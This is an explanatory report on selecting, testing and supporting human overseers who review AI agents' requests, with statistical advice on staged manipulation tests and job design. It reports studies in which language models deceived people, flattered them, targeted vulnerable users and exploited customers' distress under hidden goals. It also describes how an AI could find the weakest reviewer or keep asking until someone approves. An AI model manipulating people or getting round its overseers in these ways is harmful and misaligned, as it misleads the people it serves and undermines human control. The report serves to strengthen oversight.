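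The Kenyan scam test also shows how much luck can contribute to a good result. Before anyone saw the tips, 12% of participants in the study by Kubilay and colleagues classified all six messages correctly. On average, people recognised 74% of scams and 66% of genuine messages. If everyone had exactly that skill and all messages of each type were equally hard, about 13% would have got all six right by chance. Some of the top scorers may have been more skilled, but six messages aren't enough to identify them.

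Sensitivity is particularly hard to measure because it depends on two error rates. The estimates of d′ for candidates A and B differ by only 0.29, but with 20 messages of each kind, their standard errors would be roughly 0.45 and 0.55. If the percentages in the example were the candidates' true rates, a repeat of the test would rank B above A about one time in three. With 100 messages of each kind, this would still happen almost one time in five.

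The difference in false alarms is much easier to detect. B wrongly flags 12 of the 20 honest messages and A flags only 4, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. A test of this length can therefore identify candidates who distrust nearly everything, and probably those who believe nearly everything, but it can't reliably rank two people with similar sensitivity.

Forty conversations of up to five minutes each would take up to 3 hours and 20 minutes, not counting any with a neutral assistant. Splitting them between two days would make the test less tiring and show whether candidates perform similarly on both days. Short written cases are faster and could make up part of the test, but they put candidates under less pressure.

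Adding more test messages helps only if they cover what the employer wants to know about. Sixty messages that all use false deadlines would very reliably measure how someone responds to false deadlines, but not how they respond to other tactics.

### Candidates who expect to be manipulated

Applicants who know that the adviser may be lying will look harder for lies than they would at work. Kubilay and colleagues told participants that their task was to identify scams. They note that they can't say how well the results predict what people do in practice.

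An employer can make the test less obvious by describing it, truthfully, as an exercise in reviewing an AI agent's work, and by including ordinary mistakes and routine requests. Making manipulation as rare as it is at work would be more realistic, but the test would be far too long. If only 5% of cases were manipulative, a candidate would have to judge 400 cases to see 20 manipulative ones. A sensible compromise is to use a high share of manipulative cases when hiring and stage occasional manipulative requests afterwards, as airports stage threats to test their screeners.

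The order of the cases matters too, because a system can behave honestly for a long time before it manipulates anyone. In a chess experiment that Liu re-analysed, the AI's advice was right 80% of the time for 20 trials and then 20% of the time. The share of good final moves fell from 70% just before the change to 21% in the next five trials, and recovered only to 33% in the five after that. People's own first choices didn't drop similarly, so the decline came from following the advice.

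Jones and colleagues similarly found that a model persuaded 90% of people who had seen it argue for the correct answer four times in a row, compared with 55% of those who had seen it do so half the time. Both groups had learned the correct answer after every conversation. A test that mixes good and bad advice from the start may therefore make candidates warier than they would be with a system that has given them good advice for months. At least one part of the test should begin with a long run of honest advice.

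Candidates shouldn't learn the correct answers until the end, because feedback during the test would make the later cases easier to resist.

### A test model that is weaker than the real one

The model in the test may be easier to resist than the one the overseer will face. Jones and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in their first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. Counting only questions that both models received, GPT-4.5 abandoned its position in 4.6% of the conversations in which it had to defend a false answer. GPT-5 never did so in 702 conversations. GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5. When defending a false answer, it made misleading statements in 84% of conversations, compared with 66% for GPT-4.5. A candidate who had learned to resist GPT-4.5's flattery would have prepared for a tactic that GPT-5 rarely used.

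When a model gives up its position, the person it is trying to persuade looks more resistant than they are. When the participant and the model disagreed at first, the model succeeded 71% of the time if it held its position and 8% if it didn't. GPT-4.5 backed down in 54% of the conversations in which it had to defend the false answer to a question about how quickly a sourdough starter grows. An employer should test every case beforehand, drop those that the model can't argue convincingly, and read the transcripts before giving anyone credit for resisting.

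The transcripts also show whether any manipulation took place. Akbulut and colleagues used a second language model to find manipulative techniques in the conversations, after checking its judgements against thousands of human ratings. An employer could use a similar method and have a person review a sample of the results.

A live model gives every candidate a slightly different test. A fixed script is fairer in that respect, but can't respond to what the candidate says. One solution is to give everyone the same opening message and a fixed list of false claims, and let the model improvise only its replies to objections.

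Whatever the test format, the employer should record the model's version and instructions with the scores. A result from one model may not apply to its successor, so a major upgrade of the deployed system is a reason to retest overseers.

### Leaked cases

Candidates talk to one another, and a case that appears online can become useless within a day. Candidates who have studied leaked cases would look resistant without being better prepared for manipulation they haven't seen, like McGuire's students who had read only rebuttals.

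An employer therefore needs many more cases than any one candidate will see, and has to replace them regularly. Including a few new cases in each session makes leaks easier to detect. If candidates do much better on old cases than on new ones of similar difficulty, the old ones have probably leaked.

### Consent and debriefing

A staged test deceives candidates, so they need to agree to it beforehand and learn the truth afterwards. Telling them that some deception will occur need not defeat the purpose. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the consent form said that some deception was necessary, and the instructions warned that the adviser might be wrong and told participants to think critically. The model still persuaded 79% of them on the final question. An employer can give a similar general warning without saying which cases are manipulative.

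After the experiment, participants learned that the adviser had been a language model instructed to argue for particular answers, and received all the questions with the correct answers. Akbulut and colleagues showed participants a video and an explanatory text, then quizzed them to check that they had understood. Without a debriefing, participants may leave with a false belief about a medicine or an investment. Akbulut and colleagues also invented the funds, supplements and charities in their studies, so the false information was less likely to affect anyone's real decisions.

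Job applicants are in a weaker position than volunteers. They may feel unable to refuse a test if they could be rejected for refusing, and failing may embarrass them in front of a future manager. The employer can reduce the harm by explaining the general procedure before people apply, letting them stop a conversation that upsets them, and keeping individual transcripts from their future colleagues. The adviser shouldn't use anything about a candidate's private life.

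A full debriefing makes leaks more likely, since candidates learn which cases were manipulative and how. But withholding the explanation to protect the test would leave them with false beliefs, so it is better to explain everything, even though that means writing new cases.

The law may impose further conditions. Akbulut and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act bans manipulative AI practices only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A carefully designed exercise would therefore probably not fall under the ban, but the Act's rules for high-risk hiring systems could apply to a system that manipulates applicants and scores their responses. An employer should get legal advice before running the test, particularly if it operates in several countries.

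Approving a staged request at work must not delete a real file or send a real payment. Overseers who know that some requests are fake might dismiss a real emergency as another test, so the employer should tell them to treat every request as real. The system should reveal that a request was staged as soon as the overseer has dealt with it, before anyone else spends time on it.

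## Selecting overseers with an imperfect measure

Even a carefully built test will predict only roughly how well an overseer resists manipulation at work. A rough prediction can still be better than choosing at random. An employer can calculate the improvement, which is small for self-ratings.

### The gain from selection

Suppose that scores and later performance both follow bell curves, and that an employer hires the highest scorers. Gempp (2026), in *Utility Analysis Methods for Personnel Selection*, a software manual, gives a formula for how far the people hired will outperform the average applicant:

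gain = r × φ(z)/s

Here r is the validity coefficient, s is the share of applicants hired, z is the cut-off score in standard deviations above the average, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. The fraction φ(z)/s is the average score of the people hired. If the employer hires the top fifth, z is 0.84 and φ(z) is 0.28, so their average score is 0.28/0.2 = 1.40 standard deviations above the average for all applicants. The gain in performance is 1.40 times the validity coefficient.

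A gain of 0.14 standard deviations is hard to picture. The Taylor-Russell method, from 1939, instead classes people as suitable or unsuitable and estimates what share of those hired will be suitable. In this table, half of all applicants are suitable and the employer hires the top fifth.

| Validity coefficient | Average gain, in standard deviations | Suitable people among those hired |
|---|---|---|
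| −0.20 | −0.28 | 39% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 56% |
| 0.30 | 0.42 | 67% |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 78% |

In the experiments on spotting deception, the correlation between self-ratings and skill was mostly around 0.1. If the same were true of overseers, an employer who used self-ratings to fill ten posts from fifty applicants would hire 5.6 suitable people on average, compared with 5 by choosing at random. If the least resistant applicants exaggerate most, the correlation could be negative, in which case choosing at random would be better.

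Any measure is worth less when the employer has few applicants to choose from. With a validity of 0.50, if an employer hires 80% of applicants, only 57% of those hired will be suitable. A measure is also worth less when nearly everyone is suitable. If 90% of applicants would do the job well and the employer hires half of all applicants, even a validity of 0.90 raises the share of suitable hires by only about 10 percentage points. A validity of 0.30 raises it by the same amount when half the applicants are suitable.

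To decide whether a better test is worth its price, an employer can multiply the extra gain by the money value of one standard deviation of performance, the number of people hired and the years they stay. If one standard deviation is worth $20,000 a year and ten overseers stay for two years, raising the validity from 0.10 to 0.30 would be worth 0.28 × $20,000 × 10 × 2 = $112,000, or $2,240 for each of the fifty applicants. The weak point is the $20,000, which is a guess, because one wrongly approved payment could cost more than years of ordinary mistakes.

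### Uses for a self-rating

An employer who has test scores would hardly improve selection by adding the self-rating, even though it is free. If the test has a validity of 0.40, the self-rating has a validity of 0.10, and the two correlate at 0.15, the best possible weighting of the two has a validity of 0.402. Weighting them equally lowers the validity to 0.33, because the test then counts for only half the total. An interviewer who gives a confident manner as much weight as the test results would make a similar mistake.

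A self-rating is more useful after hiring, for comparison with the test result. Before the test, the employer asks each candidate to predict how many of the 20 manipulative messages she will catch and how many of the 20 honest ones she will wrongly flag. Someone who predicted 19 catches and made 12 needs to see the eight messages she missed, seven more than she expected. Sagarin and colleagues found that showing people they had been fooled helped them resist deceptive adverts. The employer shouldn't use the gap between prediction and result to decide whom to hire, though, because it mostly reflects the test result.

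Interviewers could ask about habits instead of asking for a self-rating. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues re-examined decades of research on hiring methods and found that the best predictors of job performance were specific to the job, such as structured interviews, work samples and tests of job knowledge. General measures of personality and ability tended to do worse. An account of what someone checked before approving a particular payment is close to a work sample.

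Three useful questions would be:

- Tell me about a time when you approved something that later turned out to be wrong. What had you checked?
- Tell me about a time when you asked a colleague to look at a decision you already felt fairly sure about.
- Tell me about a time when you reported a doubt and it proved unfounded. What happened afterwards?

The interviewer should ask everyone the same questions and score the answers against a guide written beforehand. A former manager can confirm an incident more easily than a trait.

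Sackett and colleagues studied overall job performance, not resistance to manipulation, and they stress that the validity of every method varied considerably between settings. They also note that work samples and knowledge tests don't suit jobs that people learn after being hired. An employer who trains raters from scratch can't expect applicants to already know how to read a log.

### Validating the measure with 30 overseers

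The obvious way to test a measure is to compare overseers' scores with their performance. ACT (2017), an American testing organisation, suggests at least 30 employees as a rule of thumb for a validation study. Thirty is far too few to show whether the measure works, and few organisations will have many more overseers than that in the same job.

Suppose that a study of 30 overseers finds a correlation of 0.20. To calculate the range of true values compatible with it, statisticians convert the correlation to a scale on which sampling error is roughly constant:

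½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) ± 1.96/√(n − 3)

With r = 0.20 and n = 30, the Fisher transformation gives 0.203 ± 0.377, which converts back to a 95% confidence interval for r of about −0.17 to 0.52. If the employer took the top fifth of applicants by score, their average resistance could be anywhere from 0.24 standard deviations below the applicant average to 0.73 above it. The employer can't tell from this study whether to use the measure, ignore it or prefer people with low scores.

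Testing for statistical significance doesn't solve the problem. With 30 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.20, the study has less than a one in five chance of finding a significant result, and any it does find will overstate the correlation, making it almost twice its true size or more. An employer would need about 194 overseers for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.20. Schmidt (1993) criticised the belief that a small local study can establish a test's validity in one workplace, because sampling error alone makes the results of such studies vary widely.

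An employer can observe only the overseers it hired. If it hired them for their high scores, their scores will be close together, which weakens the correlation between scores and resistance to manipulation. A measure that has a correlation of 0.30 with resistance among all applicants would have a correlation of only about 0.15 among the top fifth of scorers. Sackett and colleagues argue that this effect is usually small when researchers test existing employees who were hired on some other basis, so an employer could try a new test on its present overseers before using it on applicants.

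The study also needs a trustworthy record of who performed well. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) calls this the "criterion problem". It is severe for overseers because nobody records the manipulation they fail to notice, so an overseer who approves everything may have the cleanest record. Staged requests at work would give a better record if they include honest ones and differ from the cases in the hiring test.

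Employers could pool their results. Seven employers with 30 overseers each would have 210 in total, enough to detect a modest correlation if they all used the same test and recorded performance the same way. Until then, an employer is choosing a test mainly because it resembles the job, and should treat the scores as rough evidence.

### Turning away modest or anxious candidates

An employer who rejects applicants for low self-ratings will lose many of the best ones. If self-ratings correlated with resistance at 0.10, and the employer interviewed only applicants whose self-ratings were above the median, 44% of the most resistant fifth would be turned away before they took any test. They could easily include a candidate who thinks he is as persuadable as most people.

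Whether a cut-off makes sense depends on the cost of each mistake. Let C be the cost of hiring an unsuitable person and B the cost of rejecting a suitable one. Hiring a candidate is worthwhile if the probability that he is suitable is greater than:

C/(C + B)

If hiring a bad overseer and rejecting a good one are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. If the bad hire is four times as harmful, which might be true for someone who approves database deletions, the threshold is 80%.

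If self-ratings have a validity of 0.10 and half of applicants are suitable, a candidate whose self-rating is two standard deviations above average has a 58% chance of being suitable, and one whose self-rating is two standard deviations below average has a 42% chance. No self-rating could put a candidate above the 80% threshold. On a test with a validity of 0.50, the same two scores would mean chances of about 88% and 12%, so a cut-off could be reasonable.

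Rejecting modest people can also be unfair to whole groups. In the Nigerian fraud study, for example, men reported more confidence than women. If 50% of men but 35% of women passed a self-rating cut-off, women would pass at 70% of the men's rate, and the employer would have almost no evidence that the cut-off selected better overseers. In the United States, a neutral hiring rule that disadvantages a protected group without justification can break civil rights law.

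Anxiety should be considered separately because it can lower a candidate's score in a staged test without making her easier to manipulate. If she also makes many mistakes with the neutral assistant, anxiety may be the reason. Someone who worries about missing things may check more than her colleagues do. Giving her a practice session and a second attempt with new cases would be a small burden on the employer compared with losing a careful reviewer.

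### The weakest reviewer

The calculations so far concern the average overseer. An average can be misleading if an AI system can approach several people, since it may need only one of them to agree.

Suppose that a team has ten overseers. Nine of them approve 2% of manipulative requests and the tenth approves 40%, so the average is 5.8%. A system that sends one request to a randomly chosen overseer succeeds 5.8% of the time. If it can send the request to each of them in turn until somebody agrees, it succeeds 50% of the time:

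1 − 0.98⁹ × 0.60 ≈ 0.50

If the AI can find out who the tenth overseer is, it has a 40% chance of succeeding with one request and an 87% chance with four.

If the nine strong reviewers gave in 1% of the time instead of 2%, the system's chance of success with the whole team would fall only from 50% to 45%. If the tenth gave in 10% of the time instead of 40%, that chance would fall to 25%. For a team like this, identifying the weakest reviewer matters more than finding the strongest applicant. A staged test is also better suited to identifying the weakest reviewer, because a short test can pick out someone who gives in 40% of the time but can't separate 1% from 2%.

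Models can learn to find such people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to earn approval from simulated users. In one setting the model acted as a therapist, and some users approved of replies that encouraged harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users approved of such replies, the model learned to recognise those users and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little change in the model.

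The simulation made vulnerable people easier to identify than they would be at work, because the vulnerable users had background descriptions implying they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. But the result matters for raters, whose ratings train models in much the same way. If one rater in fifty rewards flattery, the model might learn to flatter only that rater, and the team's average ratings would look normal. An employer could have several raters rate the same responses and look for anyone who consistently disagrees with the rest.

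People can also reveal their vulnerabilities in conversation. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models a hidden business goal and sent them messages from invented customers. In one case, an airline customer who said money was very tight could choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. Without the goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take it.

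Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or money trouble in this way. Among the nine open-source models, saying "I feel very anxious about this" instead of "I feel calm about this" raised the rate of exploitative replies by 6.7 percentage points more than the goal alone did. For money trouble the figure was 10.4 points. Not every sign of weakness increased exploitation, since customers who said they understood little were exploited less than those who claimed some knowledge.

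Jiang and colleagues studied what the models wrote, not whether anyone followed the advice, so their results don't justify rejecting anxious applicants. They do give a reason to keep unnecessary details about an overseer's worries, such as being behind on her work or afraid of her manager, out of her conversations with the system.

An employer can also make the weakest reviewer harder for an AI system to reach. Software outside the system's control should assign requests at random, and the system shouldn't receive reviewers' names or a record of who approved what. If one reviewer refuses a request, the next reviewer to get it should see the refusal and the reason for it. Otherwise the system can keep asking until someone says yes.

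### Second reviewers, time and rotation

These precautions are part of job design, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes as an overlooked aspect of AI oversight. Good job design protects overseers whether or not the employer judged them correctly at the interview.

A second overseer adds less protection if both tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two overseers each approve 20% of manipulative requests. If their mistakes are independent, both will approve only 4%. But if one manipulative request in ten contains an argument good enough to fool anyone, and each overseer independently approves about 11% of the rest, each still approves 20% overall, and both will approve about 11%. The second overseer's judgment is more independent if he sees the request and the log before the system's argument or the first overseer's verdict.

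The second reviewer should also be able to block the request, because people may give a colleague's advice less weight than a machine's. In an experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. However, a veto also causes more honest requests to be refused. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 10% of honest requests, independently of the other, the pair will refuse 19%. It therefore makes sense to require two approvals for a large payment but not for renaming a file.

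Overseers also need time and permission to refuse. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI*, the capacity to intervene depends on authority, skill, willingness and an accurate understanding of the situation, and on coordination if several people share the work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that when employers measure how much work gets through, overriding a system shouldn't harm an overseer's career. An approver with a target of 60 requests an hour has one minute for each, so if checking the log takes three minutes, only an approver who skips checks can meet the target and look productive.

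Rotation limits how long one person works with the same system. The case for it is indirect. Jones and colleagues found that a good track record made an AI adviser more persuasive, so a newcomer who hasn't had months of good advice from a system may question it more readily. But participants in those experiments relied heavily on AI advice from the start and became warier only when they saw evidence of mistakes. A newcomer may also miss oddities that an experienced overseer would recognise. Swapping some of a team's cases each week would keep that experience available and probably be safer than replacing the whole team at once.

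A new model can also change how often overseers face manipulation. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, Gemini models promoted the hidden goal in 87 to 91% of replies when their instructions stated it openly, while GPT-6.1-sol never did so in more than about 2%. An organisation that switched from GPT-6.1-sol to a Gemini model could see manipulation go from rare to common, even with the same staff. It should test how the new model behaves as well as retest its overseers.

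Most of this advice rests on reasoning and laboratory results. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI systems in real work. An employer that introduces second reviews or rotation should use staged requests before and after the change to see whether decisions improve.

### Interfaces that mark manipulation

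An interface can also flag manipulation as it happens. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* with 488 people in the United States. Each asked a chatbot for advice on a topic they felt unsure about, and the chatbot secretly tried to lead them towards a harmful view. For example, it tried to steer people who asked about managing money towards high-risk choices.

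About half the participants used an ordinary chat window, and the others used an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM users saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, along with an explanation of how the interface worked. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply labelled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. They could open the reply to see the relevant words highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. A summary showed how often the chatbot had used each kind of pressure.

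Participants rated how true a statement was from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Those with the ordinary window moved an average of 15.30 points towards the chatbot's view, while those with DISARM moved 3.30 points, or 78% less. DISARM users also trusted the chatbot's intentions less, rating them 3.51 out of 7 compared with 5.02.

Participants became about 11 points more confident in their belief whether or not they had used DISARM, so asking them how sure they felt wouldn't have shown a manager which of them it had protected.

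DISARM users put up no resistance in 40.5% of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%. People who resisted less tended to move further towards the chatbot's view (a correlation of 0.28), but this may be because people who were already harder to persuade argued more.

The large effect depended on information that an employer wouldn't have. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote down which tactic it planned to use, and DISARM read the plan. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, two of the researchers agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier barely agreed with them. The study also had no honest chatbot, so it can't show whether the tags helped people tell manipulation from good advice or just made them distrust everything. It also lasted only one session, and an overseer who sees tags every day may start to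 ignore them.

*AI Watchdog*, a study of 150 people, tested warnings that relied on a real classifier. Without warnings, participants followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Warnings that appeared during the conversation reduced this to 53.7%. When participants also had to write a response to the warning, the figure was 63.0%, which wasn't significantly different from the rate without warnings. Flattery was particularly hard to resist. Participants flagged it only 4% of the time and followed 77% of the recommendations that came with it.

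Better classifiers would still produce many false alarms where manipulation is rare. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors that identified exploitative replies with 79% accuracy on a test set in which half the replies were exploitative. A detector with the same accuracy on honest messages would wrongly tag about one in five of them. The detectors also did worse on vulnerabilities their training hadn't covered. An overseer should therefore treat a tag as a reason to open the log, and still make the usual checks on an untagged dangerous request.
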